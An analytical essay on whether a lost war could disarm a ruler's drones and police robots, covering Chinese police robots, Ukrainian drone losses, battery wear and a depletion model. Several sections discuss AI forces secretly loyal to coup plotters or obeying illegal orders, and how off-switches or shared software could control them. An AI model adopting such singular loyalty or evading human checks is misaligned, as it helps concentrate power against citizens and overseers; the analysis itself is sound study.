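# Could a lost war disarm a ruler's automated security forces?

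## How lost wars disarm rulers, and how far security forces are automated today

A ruler who governs by force depends on an organisation of soldiers, police, prison guards, informers, and the officials who pay and direct them. War puts that organisation at risk. Rulers who lost wars have often lost power soon afterwards, to a foreign army or to their own subjects, and political scientists treat overthrow by subjects as a rough kind of accountability. In *War and the Fate of Regimes*, Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller (1992) studied international wars between 1816 and 1975. They argued that governments are held accountable at home for the results of their foreign policies, so a war can, under certain conditions, lead people inside the country to overthrow the regime violently.

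A lost war leaves a ruler with fewer troops and weapons to use against a crowd at home, because the enemy has killed or captured soldiers, destroyed tanks and aircraft and overrun depots. Defeat can also make the surviving troops less willing to obey. They may have gone unpaid, they have seen comrades die for nothing, and they have reason to doubt that the ruler will last long enough to reward or punish them. Each of them has to guess whether the others will still obey. Once enough of them guess that the others will not, they may ignore an order to fire, as the Petrograd garrison did in 1917 and the sailors of the German fleet did in 1918.

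This kind of refusal is called *defection*. Soldiers, police or officials defect when they stop serving the ruler, whether they desert, stand idle or change sides. Standing idle is enough to leave a ruler unprotected, because even a hundred thousand armed men offer no protection if none of them will shoot.

Drones, ground robots and surveillance systems could in principle do the work that soldiers, police or informers now do, with few people directing them. Such a force is an *automated security force*. Some writers conclude that automation would free a ruler from needing anyone's cooperation, because machines do not mutiny. But the force can still suffer *hardware attrition*, the loss of working machines through destruction, wear, missing parts, or lack of power or data. A drone with an empty battery and no way to charge it counts as lost until the power returns, even if it is undamaged.

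In some past cases, defection has removed most of a ruler's usable force within days or weeks of a defeat. Whether a lost war could disarm a ruler with automated forces depends on whether hardware attrition would remove as large a share, as fast and as reliably. The losses need not be total, since a force fails once it is too small to control the streets. But a ruler who owned far more machines than the job required may be safe even after heavy losses. Timing could matter as much as quantity. Soldiers tend to refuse orders when the ruler most needs them, with the crowd in front of them. A shortage of spare parts might take months to weaken the force, and by then the ruler may have made peace and started importing again.

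### Five kinds of security work

Automation has gone much further in some parts of security work than in others, so it helps to look separately at finding people, tracking them, deterring crowds, arresting and killing.

Finding means picking out the people the ruler wants from a whole population. Cameras with image-recognition software can do this on a larger scale than any network of informers could, and newer machines carry the cameras around. *Robotic dog plays officer* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system shown at a police-technology expo in Lianyungang, in eastern China, whose drones take off and land on their own, fly routine patrols and stream live video. NORINCO, a Chinese state-owned arms company, has built a humanoid robot named Fuxi that can identify people and raise an alert on sentry duty, according to Global Times' *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026). People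 still decide whom to look for and must judge whether a match is correct, but this takes few people, and they can do it from a desk far from any crowd.

Tracking means following somebody who has already been found. It once required a team of plainclothes officers for each suspect, but phone-location records and networked cameras now do much of it continuously. Machines have probably replaced more labour in tracking than in any other security function, though nobody seems to have measured this. People are still needed at the end, because a track is of little use to a ruler unless somebody goes to the address where it stops.

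Deterring a crowd is a different task because it depends on what people in the crowd expect to happen if they stay. There is little evidence that machines can do this. OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists riot control among the uses of the humanoids that Chinese firms showed at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. An AI system wrote that summary, so it deserves little weight by itself. The Global Times report on Fuxi, which NORINCO showed at the same event, mentions reconnaissance, patrols and sentry duty but not riot control. Fuxi can also copy a human operator's movements in real time, but each robot then needs its own operator. This keeps the operator out of danger but doesn't reduce the number of people who would have to agree to face a crowd.

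Police in Chinese cities also still rely on people. In Shenzhen in May 2026, humanoid robots from the firm EngineAI patrolled with a SWAT team, according to The Star's *Could ‘robo-cops’ replace some traffic police roles in China?* (2026). They did not replace the team. That October, police in Hangzhou, a large city near Shanghai, used a human wall to steer holiday crowds along a lakeside shopping street, according to 高 and 李's report in the city's daily paper, *累计投入安保警力13.3万人次 杭州公安圆满完成国庆假期安保工作* (2026).

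As far as the public record shows, machines that arrest people exist only as exhibits. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) describes the closest example, a robot dog at the Lianyungang expo that fires a net at anyone who raises a knife in front of it. Its makers have trained it to respond on its own to more than 200 situations. A similar robot dog in Beijing, made by NEXWISE, locks on to a designated target and throws a net five to ten metres, and one version can fire two nets in succession. The procedure NEXWISE proposes for actual use is more modest than the demonstration. The dog identifies the suspect, an operator controls the launcher remotely, and personnel on the spot handle the suspect (Global Times, *Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications*, 2026).

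The last step is the hardest to automate, because somebody has to take the man out of the net, handcuff him, drive him to a cell and guard him there. The Star cites an April 2026 report by the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a German think-tank, which found that Chinese humanoids still struggle with fine manipulation, hand-eye coordination and multi-step tasks. Handcuffing a person who resists involves all three. MERICS also found that the robots mostly run on fixed programs or under remote control and seldom act autonomously.

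Killing is easier to automate than arresting, because a weapon only has to reach a person's body. Drones have killed soldiers in large numbers in the war in Ukraine, usually with a human pilot choosing the target. Police in Dallas killed a gunman in 2016 with an explosive charge on a remote-controlled robot. AsiaOne's *From dance floor to war* (2026) describes Chinese preparations to use humanoid robots in combat. These cases involve war or a single armed suspect, and there seems to be no public record of a government letting machines choose targets in a crowd of its own citizens. The obstacle to doing so is less technical than the obstacle to automating arrests. A ruler could therefore have machines that can shoot into a crowd well before having machines that can disperse it and make mass arrests.

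### Robot police in Chinese cities

The most detailed public figures on police robots at work come from China, mainly from state media, city governments and manufacturers. The figures cover work with traffic and tourists, and none of the robots has had to face a hostile crowd. But they give some idea of how long such robots can stay on duty and which tasks the robots hand back to people.

Chengdu, in southwest China, began trials with five robots on its busiest square in June 2025. Xinhua's *Robocops hit Chinese city streets* (2025) reported that some have wheels, some have four legs and some are humanoid. They work in pairs, rotate every two to three hours and return to their charging docks by themselves. They send live footage and alerts to command centres, which then assist nearby officers. The robots probably rotate so they can recharge, though Xinhua gives no reason. If the pairs take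 turns, the city needs five robots to keep two on the square.

In a larger experiment, Hangzhou's traffic police put 15 robots at busy junctions and around West Lake, the city's main tourist sight, on 1 May 2026. Each stands 1.88 metres tall on a wheeled base, makes the standard traffic gestures in time with the lights, and uses cameras, radar and onboard computing to spot riders without helmets or who have crossed the stop line. *China deploys robots to help police control traffic*, a Reuters story in The Citizen, adds that the robots move between set positions from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control, while officers can monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. Strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can interfere with the sensors.

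China's traffic police robots cannot stop anyone. If a rider ignores three reminders, the robot files a record with the traffic police's warning centre, where a person decides what to do. The Next Web's *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* attributes this limit to the robots' design and notes that Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment. The traffic police have not disclosed how many of these records led to a penalty. Many riders comply at the first reminder, and one Hangzhou officer told a local newspaper that people accept reminders more readily from the robots than from human police. It is hard to know how many riders would still comply if they stopped believing that officers backed up the robots.

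The Hangzhou government's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* reports that the robots have worked 647.7 hours and issued more than 25,000 warnings since 1 May. The city does not say when the count ended or state outright that it covers all 15 robots, so it is unclear how much each one works. If the total does cover all 15 and runs for the 60 days to the end of June, each robot worked about 43 hours, or 43 minutes a day, which is very little for a machine meant to relieve a police officer.

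The count more likely ended within days of the launch. Forty-three hours over the five-day May holiday is 8.6 hours a day, and Xinhua's *China's robot police patrol cities during Labor Day holiday* (2026) reported that the robots worked eight to nine hours a day. The number of warnings also fits. The Star reported 11,897 in the first three days, and at that pace the squad would have passed 25,000 in a little over six days. By mid-September the total exceeded 230,000, according to 骆 and 李 (2026), in *劝导交通违法23万余次 日均在岗9小时以上 杭州这位“交警”又有新技能了*. They report that the robots were on the street from 7.30 a.m. to 6.30 p.m. with a midday stop for charging, which leaves an average of more than nine hours a day on duty. The figure of 43 minutes is therefore almost certainly wrong.

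If each robot works nine hours a day, a city would need nearly three to watch one junction around the clock, not counting any under repair. But the nine-hour timetable may reflect the hours of heavy traffic more than any battery limit.

The robots seem to save labour within their narrow job. 骆 and 李 report that they cut the police workload at key junctions by 30 to 50 per cent during peak hours, and Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026) described a robot directing traffic at a busy crossing with no officer present. Nobody outside has checked how well the machines perform. SUPCON, which makes the Hangzhou robots, says they recognise violations with more than 95 per cent accuracy, but Reuters could not verify the company's figures.

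The number of robots is also very small. SUPCON counted nearly 50 of its robots in about eight cities in August 2026 and expected close to 200 by the end of the year. Over the National Day holiday that October, the Hangzhou police alone recorded 133,000 officer deployments, or about 19,000 a day. They also used many machines. 高 and 李 list drones over the expressways and old towns, robot dogs and driverless vehicles in a wetland park, and a patrol robot by the lake. A group of retired officers had volunteered to go back on patrol in the same wetland park.

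Hangzhou's police are a *mixed force*, in which machines find or watch people while humans make the arrests and do the shooting. Every security force today is mixed, including Iran's, which pairs electronic surveillance with armed men in the streets. Past defeats are therefore only indirect evidence of what would happen to an automated force. They can show how quickly a beaten state loses equipment and how quickly its soldiers and police stop obeying, but the two usually happen together, and each makes the other worse. No ruler has yet lost a war while holding enough machines to do without soldiers and police, so past defeats can't show whether losing equipment would be enough to disarm such a ruler.

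## Three views on whether defeat could disarm automated forces

No lost war has directly tested whether defeat would disarm a ruler's automated security forces, so any answer has to rest on what the machines need and what an enemy can take away. There are at least three views. The *fragility view* is that defeat would disarm machines more surely than it disarms loyal soldiers. The *endurance view* is that enough machines would survive defeat to hold down an unarmed population. The *return-to-people view* is that machine failure matters because it forces the ruler to rely again on people, who can refuse orders.

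Nobody seems to have defended any of these three views at length. The writers they draw on were mostly discussing coups, the decline of democracy or wars between states. Some of the premises below therefore come from named writers, and the rest are assumptions the arguments need.

### The shared premise

All three views accept that automation could remove a ruler's need for human cooperation, at least while the machines run. The fullest case for this is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research group on AI strategy. The report notes that even dictators rely on soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and that these people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power. AI systems doing the same work could have what the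 report calls singular loyalty, meaning that they obey one person or a small group. A ruler with such robots could put down a protest without anyone else's agreement. Strikes would also lose their power, because AI could replace the strikers.

War matters in their argument mainly as a reason to automate in haste. In one scenario, a military buys robots to replace human soldiers as tensions with a rival power rise. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots would carry out an illegal order. Even a partly automated army could be dangerous, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the rest of the army from intervening. But their argument is explicitly about AI far more capable than anything available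 when they wrote, including robots that can fully replace a human soldier.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach the same premise without assuming a coup or a plot. They expect states to automate gradually, under pressure from rivals and costs, and citizens to lose influence as the state stops needing them. On their account, security forces restrain a government in two ways. Soldiers and police could overthrow it, or stand aside while others do, if it mistreats them or the part of the population they come from too badly. They can also refuse particular orders, as whole organisations or as individuals. Automation weakens both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a state break up unrest before it puts any pressure on the government.

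*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a paper on how automation could undermine democracy, restates the argument more cautiously. It lists cheaper repression and less reliance on citizens as soldiers among the dangers, but considers drones unlikely to replace all military personnel in the near term. It also mentions forecasts that autonomous weapons will spread to groups outside government within two decades, which would give rulers a new reason to appease their subjects.

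The main text of Forethought's report treats supply mostly as a source of strength for automated forces. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 once production scales up, and it describes a future in which factories make weapons with no human workers. The only attacks on the machines it discusses are hacks. The AI systems that design a military's equipment may reuse the same software across most of it, so a few flaws could let an attacker into most of the machines. The report also calls for autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch under human control. It does not discuss bombing, power cuts or spare parts.

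In their chapter on the economy, Kulveit and colleagues say AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, but their discussion of security forces does not mention supply, upkeep or attack.

These omissions are reasonable, since both works are about how people could lose control of a state rather than what happens when the state loses a war, but they leave a gap. A ruler who no longer needs the garrison's consent because he has loyal machines may still need batteries, a power station and a willing supplier of motors to keep them running. A victorious enemy may have more influence over those than it ever had over the garrison.

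### The fragility view

The strongest version of the fragility view goes roughly like this:

1. An automated force works only while it has sound parts, electricity and data, and some of its machines also need computing done elsewhere.
2. These supplies come through long chains, which at some stages depend on a few sources, often in other countries.
3. An enemy who is winning a war can cut the chains and has a military reason to do so.
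4. A loyal soldier needs little more than a rifle, ammunition and food, which are easier to find in a beaten country.
5. Therefore, a defeat could disarm an automated force in circumstances in which loyal soldiers would have gone on holding down the population.

Wyatt (2023) clearly holds the first two premises, arguing in *Examining Supply Chain Risks in Autonomous Weapon Systems and Artificial Intelligence* that taking the human out of a weapon places "the entirety of the burden" of making it work on manufactured components. A soldier can notice a misaligned rifle scope and correct for it, but nobody is there to notice the same fault in an autonomous weapon.

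Wyatt, a researcher at RAND Australia, then lists what the components depend on. Complex AI needs a great deal of computing power, cooling and data. It also needs continual updates and maintenance, which become harder to get once a manufacturer moves on to newer models. The most capable chips come mainly from Taiwan, and only a few countries supply most rare earth metals, so a blockade or an embargo could interrupt the supply of either. A sole supplier can also raise prices or demand political favours. Wyatt argues that making the key components at home does not remove the risk, because an adversary can still interfere with the supply of raw materials. Buying from suppliers in many countries gives thieves and saboteurs more places to work.

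Wyatt also supports the part of the third premise about embargoes and blockades. Zachary Kallenborn, a PhD researcher at King's College London, supports the part about physical attack. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes him as expecting more cyber and physical attacks on data centres if they become hubs for military information. Kallenborn had earlier suggested that drone wars could spread far beyond the original battlefield, as each side tries to hit the remote command centres and data centres that control the other's unmanned systems. This is already partly true of the war in Ukraine. Russia is trying to cut Ukraine's access to the distant data centres that its fastest military decisions rely on, according to the Atlantic Council (2026).

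Kallenborn, who also co-wrote a study of choke points in the world's infrastructure, told Kahn that hardly any of the senior officials he spoke to were thinking systematically about these risks. If that's right, a ruler who automates the police may create weak points that nobody in the government has looked for.

No named writer holds the fourth premise or the conclusion. Wyatt's rifle scope example comes close, but Wyatt writes about wars between states and never compares an automated police force with a human one after a defeat. The fourth premise also makes the view look stronger than it may be, because it compares automated forces with loyal soldiers, and a beaten ruler tends to run short of those. A ruler choosing between machines and actual soldiers would have to weigh the chance of a blackout against the chance of a mutiny.

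Cutting off the supply of chips would also disarm a ruler slowly. It stops new drones from being built, but existing ones keep flying until their parts wear out, one drone at a time, which could take months or years. Machines can fail as suddenly as a garrison can mutiny only if they have a *shared point of failure*, meaning one facility, link or supplier whose loss stops many machines at once. A power grid could be one, and so could the reused software that worries Forethought.

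It is hard to say how common such points would be. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson said that a real automated military would consist of hundreds of AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, and that the idea of robots replacing soldiers one for one was a simplification. This variety would make it less likely that one software flaw could stop everything. But the ruler would also need hundreds of kinds of spare parts, and the variety would help little if all the equipment charged from the same grid.

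### The endurance view

Someone who thinks the machines would survive can argue as follows:

1. Holding down unarmed people takes far fewer and simpler machines than fighting an army.
2. A ruler can stock such machines before a war, hide them, keep them away from the front and repair the ones that break.
3. An enemy concentrates on the forces that threaten it and may stop fighting once these are gone.
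4. Machines that survive a defeat do not desert.
5. Therefore, a ruler can lose a war, along with most of the equipment that fought it, and still have enough machines to stay in power.

The fourth premise is the shared premise applied to a beaten state. Forethought, like Kulveit and colleagues, can therefore be counted as holding it, provided that the ruler keeps control of the machines' software. Davidson comes closest to holding the first premise. On AXRP, he described a president who ignores the usual checks on power and orders drones to clear away protesters. He said the drones probably wouldn't shoot everyone but would make people go home.

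Davidson also thought that a coup might need only a tenth of a military's AI systems to be secretly loyal to the plotters, if the other nine-tenths did nothing in a crisis. This is only weak evidence that a ruler could survive losing nine-tenths of the machines, and Davidson doesn't draw that conclusion. His reasoning about how small groups win comes from Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, a book on military coups. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters succeed by making victory look certain, for instance by capturing a radio station and announcing it. A tenth of the army can be enough for this because it only has to keep the rest passive, which is a smaller job than patrolling every hostile city in a country. A ruler who has just lost a war will also find it harder to look like a winner, although with no human soldiers left in the garrison, only the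 crowd would need convincing.

No named author defends the second premise as applied to a ruler's police machines. It seems plausible for small drones and cameras, which fit in a garage, but less plausible for the systems that charge and direct them.

A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 forum post on military technology and democracy, offered some support for the third premise, arguing that bombing can destroy a state's power to act abroad but can't create political change at home. The post itself shares the endurance view's pessimism. It suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would balk at, that finding and killing dissenters may become cheap, and that governments may find mass protests easy to ignore.

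In the forum comments, one reader argued that a ruler wouldn't need popular consent as long as robots could hold the mines needed to build more robots. Another replied that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless their owner was willing to kill or drive out the people living there. A third said that the two sides agreed about the mechanism but disagreed about whether a ruler would be willing to go that far. The comments have no data behind them, but they identify that willingness as a condition the endurance view needs.

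The condition matters even more for today's machines, which can watch people and could kill them but can't make arrests. A ruler left with only these machines after a defeat would have to choose between watching a protest and firing on it. Whether the ruler could stay in power depends less on how many machines survive than on whether the ruler is willing to fire, and on whether massacres would end the protests or spread them.

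The first premise also assumes that the population is unarmed, which may not stay true if autonomous weapons spread as some forecasts in von Knebel's paper predict. Ordinary guns seem to make less difference. The same paper quotes an account of Libya, where civilians owned about 15.5 guns per hundred people in 2007 but still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi. This suggests that an armed population and a foreign attack can together achieve what the population could not have done alone. If so, the endurance view is most likely to hold when the foreign enemy withdraws before the uprising starts.

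### The return-to-people view

The return-to-people view doesn't require the machines to fail completely:

1. An automated force still depends on people somewhere, who make, repair, supply or guard the machines.
2. When machines fail faster than the ruler can replace them, the ruler has to give up some control or hand work back to people.
3. Those people can refuse, and a defeat gives them reasons to.
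4. Therefore, a defeat can bring back the danger of defection even if it destroys only part of the automated force.

People's ability to refuse is common ground. Kulveit and colleagues and Forethought both describe refusal as a restraint on rulers today. Neither work considers a ruler who automates and then has to rely on people again, so the second premise and the conclusion are not attributed to anyone here.

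A believer in very advanced AI would reject the first premise. One commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* thought the question depends heavily on whether making and deploying the machines will keep requiring many humans. Forethought thinks AI could eventually design and manufacture weapons without human involvement. If robots also did the repairs and ran the power stations, the ruler would have no workforce to fall back on and nobody who could refuse. The premise looks safe for the next several years, since every existing force still combines humans and machines.

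A made-up example shows how losing a minority of the machines could endanger a ruler. Suppose that controlling a country would take 100,000 police officers, and that machines do the work of 90,000 of them while 10,000 people do the rest. If a third of the machines fail, the ruler needs another 30,000 people, which means quadrupling the human force during a defeat. The obvious recruits are the officers whom the ruler dismissed when the machines arrived. Two-thirds of the machines still work, so it is hard to call the force disarmed, but the ruler's survival now depends on whether tens of thousands of people agree to come back.

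It is less clear that repairers could do what mutinous soldiers have done. A mechanic in a depot doesn't have to shoot anyone or face a crowd, so he may feel less pressure to refuse, and the ruler can put a guard on the depot. But while a ruler can hand a rifle to almost anybody, someone who can rebuild a drone's flight controller may be hard to replace. It's also difficult to tell a mechanic who is working slowly on purpose from one who lacks parts. Rulers can also avoid relying on their own subjects. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* notes that rulers have long recruited police from a different ethnic group than the people they police. A ruler short of technicians could hire them abroad, if any would come to a country that had just lost a war.

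A state could also leave the suppression of domestic insurrections solely to its human army from the start. Forethought suggests forbidding AI weapons to fire on a country's own citizens, an idea it calls speculative. Soldiers could then still refuse orders, in peacetime as well as after a defeat. But a ruler who bought the machines to escape refusal would be the least likely to keep such a rule.

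### Where the views part

Much of the dispute between the fragility and endurance views depends on three quantities. The *loss rate* is the share of the working stock lost in a month. The *replacement rate* is the number of machines that the ruler builds, buys or repairs in a month. The *minimum force* is the smallest number of working machines with which the ruler can still suppress open opposition. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ruler starts with 10,000 machines, loses 10 per cent of the remaining stock each month and replaces 300. The stock shrinks towards 3,000, where monthly losses equal replacements. A ruler who needs 2,000 machines to control the country never runs short, but one who needs 4,000 drops below the minimum after 19 months, by which time the war may well be over. Both views could therefore be right about different rulers.

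The calculation assumes that machines fail gradually, and the views also differ on whether they do. On the fragility view, losing the grid or a data centre could stop thousands of undamaged machines in one night. A defender of the endurance view would point to generators, to the ruler's power to ration electricity in favour of the police, and to *on-board computing*, processing done inside the drone, robot or camera so that it works without a link to a data centre. The traffic robots in Hangzhou already use it. Kallenborn's argument about command centres is weakest for machines of this kind, though they still have to charge their batteries.

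Outsiders might also stop the machines without breaking them. Forethought proposes off-switches as a protection against coups, but if a foreign supplier held the switch, it could disarm the ruler who bought the weapons. The endurance view depends on a careful ruler finding and removing such controls, or buying from a friendly state. Davidson discussed a milder form of outside control with AXRP, in which AI companies refuse to sell to autocracies or sell them systems with guardrails against seizing power. He worried that refusing would only delay autocracies, because China would eventually develop its own powerful AI and sell it to them.

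The disagreement about imports is similar. Wyatt's argument suggests that a ruler would depend on imports even after building factories. But Wyatt also notes that AI systems, though very expensive to develop first, have proved far cheaper to copy. Copying would help a defeated ruler obtain software, but would hardly help with motors, batteries or chips. Getting those depends a great deal on when the ruler makes peace. A ruler who quickly accepts the enemy's terms may be importing again before the stockpile runs out, while one who fights on under an embargo may not.

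The outcome also depends on whether the defeat reaches the forces at home. An army can lose a war abroad while the police's drones remain undamaged. Even bombing may not disable the security forces, since Iran's kept working under it in 2026. The fragility view is more plausible where soldiers and police use the same drones, chips and networks, because an enemy who cuts off the army then cuts off the police as well. A desperate ruler might also weaken the police by sending their drones to the front.

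Finally, a ruler who loses the machines doesn't automatically lose power. Somebody has to take it, and people who are hungry, frightened or busy rebuilding their houses may not try. On the return-to-people view, the outcome then depends on how many former police and soldiers agree to serve the ruler.

A ruler who kept the automated forces might still lose power. Davidson told AXRP about a military regime in Ghana that had taken power by force but handed it back to a more democratic government because discontent was so widespread. The regime needed the rest of society to cooperate for the country to function. Davidson added that sufficiently powerful AI might be able to replace those people as well. A ruler who had automated only the police would still need dockers, doctors and tax collectors, especially after a lost war.

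## How fast drones and robots are lost, and how many a ruler needs

Whether enough machines survive a defeat depends on how many the ruler had at the start, how fast they are lost and replaced, and the fewest the ruler needs. The arithmetic is simple, but there are few good figures for these quantities.

### A model of the stock

Write N₀ for the starting stock, r for the monthly loss rate, P for the replacement rate and M for the minimum force. Each month the ruler loses r times the current stock and gains P machines, so the stock moves towards P/r, where the two are equal, whether it starts above that level or below it. After t months the number of working machines is

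N(t) = P/r + (N₀ − P/r) × e^(−rt)

Suppose a ruler needs at least M machines, loses a fraction r of the stock each month, and adds P replacements a month. If P/r is above M, everyday losses will never disarm a ruler who starts with at least M machines. If replacement stops, a stock of N₀ machines falls to M after ln(N₀/M)/r months.

For example, if a ruler owns 20,000 machines, needs 5,000 and gets no replacements, the force will fall to 5,000 after about 1.39/r months, where r is the share of remaining machines lost per month. The 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 20,000/5,000. The average machine lasts 1/r months.

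| Monthly loss rate | Average life of a machine | Months until 5,000 remain, with no replacement | Monthly replacements that keep the stock from falling below 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 months | about 69 | 100 |
| 10% | 10 months | about 14 | 500 |
| 50% | 2 months | under 3 | 2,500 |

At 2 per cent, the ruler could sit out an embargo of more than five years. At 50 per cent, the machines would run short about as fast as a demoralised army might. (The formula spreads losses evenly through the month. A stock that exactly halved every month would reach 5,000 after two.)

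Stockpiling machines helps less than making them durable. Doubling the starting stock to 40,000 makes the force last another 35 months at a 2 per cent loss rate, but only about six weeks longer at 50 per cent. A small supply of new machines also helps much more when losses are low. A hundred a month is enough to sustain the force indefinitely at 2 per cent, but adds less than two months at 10 per cent.

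War can also destroy many machines at once, as it destroyed much of Iraq's armour in 1991. If it destroys three quarters of the illustrative stock, the ruler immediately falls to the minimum of 5,000, however reliable the machines were. If it destroys nine tenths, 2,000 remain. A ruler who then builds 200 a month and loses 2 per cent of the stock each month needs almost two years to get back to 5,000, and an uprising would have its best chance during that time.

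The model probably makes the ruler look safer than he is, because it assumes that a machine fails at the same rate however few are left. If the ruler keeps up the same patrols, each remaining machine has to work more hours as others are lost. If wear depends only on hours worked, a ruler who loses 400 of his 20,000 machines (2 per cent) in the first month will go on losing 400 a month. His stock will fall to 5,000 after about 38 months instead of the model's 69, and holding it there will take 400 replacements a month instead of 100. Machines bought in the same year may also wear out in the same year, so many could fail at around the same time after a long period with few losses.

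### Drone losses in Ukraine

The largest figures for drone losses come from the war in Ukraine. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study by Molloy from the Australian Army's research centre, reports that Ukrainian forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month on average in 2025. In 2025, more than 500 Ukrainian companies built 4.5 million first-person-view drones, which are small quadcopters that a pilot steers through video goggles, usually into a target. In 2022, seven companies built about 5,000 drones.

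The 2025 output averaged 375,000 drones a month, well above what the forces used. Some of the difference may be drones in storage or in transit, and the production and usage counts may not cover the same types.

Supply kept growing in 2026. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reported that the Ukrainian defence ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. The headline is wrong because receiving almost 3.7 times as many drones is a rise of almost 270 per cent, not 370, and because deliveries to one agency are not the country's production.

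Ukraine's drone units flew 449,000 combat missions in July 2026 and hit 226,000 targets, according to *Українські дронарі уразили 226 тисяч цілей окупантів за місяць* (Чиренко, 2026). Small Wars Journal gives a similar volume, 16,000 to 17,000 small drones launched a day, but a much lower success rate. Roughly 80 to 90 per cent were shot down, were jammed, broke down or otherwise failed to finish the mission. The two counts may cover different periods or define success differently, and an army has reason to overcount its own hits.

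None of these numbers is a loss rate in the model's sense. A drone that blows itself up on a truck has done its job, so it is more like ammunition than equipment. Figures from earlier in the war show how much this matters. In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think-tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month, while a Ukrainian official put losses of reconnaissance drones at 40 to 45 a day, or about 1,300 a month. Business Insider's *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023) could not tell whether RUSI had overstated the losses or officials were playing them down. The gap may partly reflect a difference in what was counted. The Times' *Death from above* (2024) reported that RUSI's total included both drones that the Russians had jammed or shot down and drones built for a single flight. If both numbers were right, reconnaissance drones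 made up about an eighth of the total.

Neither army publishes how many drones it holds, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it loses each month. But the loss rate can be estimated from the number of flights a reusable drone survives. Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, puts this at about 60 for a typical Mavic, a Chinese quadcopter that both armies use for scouting, and about 300 for its own drones, according to Army Recognition's *Ukraine's indigenous recon drones challenge China's DJI Mavic 3 across the battlefield*. The company was advertising, so the figure for its own drones may be too high. At one flight a day, 60 flights means a loss rate of about 50 per cent a month and 300 flights means about 10 per cent. The two higher rates in the table are therefore roughly those of scouting drones at the front.

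Those rates are probably too high for police work, because police drones are meant to come back and, in most countries, nobody is trying to shoot them down.

### Wear in police work

West Palm Beach, a Florida city of roughly 120,000 people, illustrates ordinary police use of drones. Its police send them to emergency calls from rooftop-style docks that launch and recharge them automatically. The city's *Aerial Drone as First Responder (DFR)* reports more than 4,200 flights and 820 flight hours since the programme's relaunch in 2024, an average of under 12 minutes per flight. The department started with two docks and added a third in October 2025, so each drone has probably flown between 1,000 and 2,000 times.

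A well-made drone should survive that with servicing. DJI (2024), the Chinese company that makes the Mavic, advises in its maintenance manual for an earlier docked model servicing the drone and replacing its wearing parts after 300 flight hours, 1,000 flights or a year, whichever comes first. It advises replacing the motors and propellers after 900 hours, 3,000 flights or two years.

There seems to be no public count of how many police drones crash or wear out in a year, so the closest substitute is civilian data. NV5, an American surveying firm, replaces its drones every two to three years, according to Sacra's *Fast-Depreciating Drone Fleets*. That implies a loss rate of about 3 to 4 per cent a month. But NV5 replaces drones largely because newer models are better, and it keeps thermal cameras for about five years. A ruler under embargo would keep flying old drones, so 2 per cent a month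 seems a fair guess for lightly used drones that nobody attacks.

Drones wear out much faster under heavy use. DJI lists a maximum flight time of 54 minutes for a newer docked drone, and a charging time of 27 minutes from 15 to 95 per cent. A drone that used that 80 per cent of its battery on each flight and then recharged, day and night, would spend nearly 15 hours a day in the air. If the intervals in the older manual still apply, it would need a service every three weeks and new motors every two months. A ruler facing protests in every city would want to fly drones this heavily, so the loss rate is likely to rise just when the ruler most needs the drones.

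There is even less evidence for legged robots. No manufacturer seems to publish a service life for its legged patrol robots, only how long they run on one charge. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Times Better Than Humans... Patrol Robots Appear in Chinese Parks* gives about four hours for a 130-kilogram robot dog in Beijing, and the Shanghai Municipal Government's *From firefighting to patrol* (2025) gives two to four hours outdoors for another Chinese model.

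When a four-legged robot runs, the force on its feet can reach three times its body weight (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026, *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*). Designers have mostly switched from hydraulic legs, which leaked and cost a lot to maintain, to electric motors, which withstand impacts better. This should help, but a robot dog that climbs stairs every day will probably still wear out sooner than a camera on a pole.

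### Batteries and repairers

A drone's battery wears out before the drone does. DJI rates the newer drone's battery for 400 cycles, where a cycle is one full charge and discharge. At one cycle a day, the battery lasts about 13 months, and a fleet of 20,000 drones would need about 1,500 new batteries a month. If the drones flew around the clock, their batteries would reach 400 cycles in less than four weeks, and the fleet would need about 25,000 new ones a month.

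Smaller, cheaper drones can do worse. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Battery State-of-health Prediction for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Predictive Maintenance*, flew a light quadcopter on each battery pack for 5 to 15 minutes at a time, until a cell failed or the pack held only 80 per cent of its original charge. Five small packs lasted an average of 58 flights each, and three packs with twice the capacity averaged 114. The test probably shortened the packs' lives, because the researchers drained each one completely after every ten flights to measure its remaining capacity.

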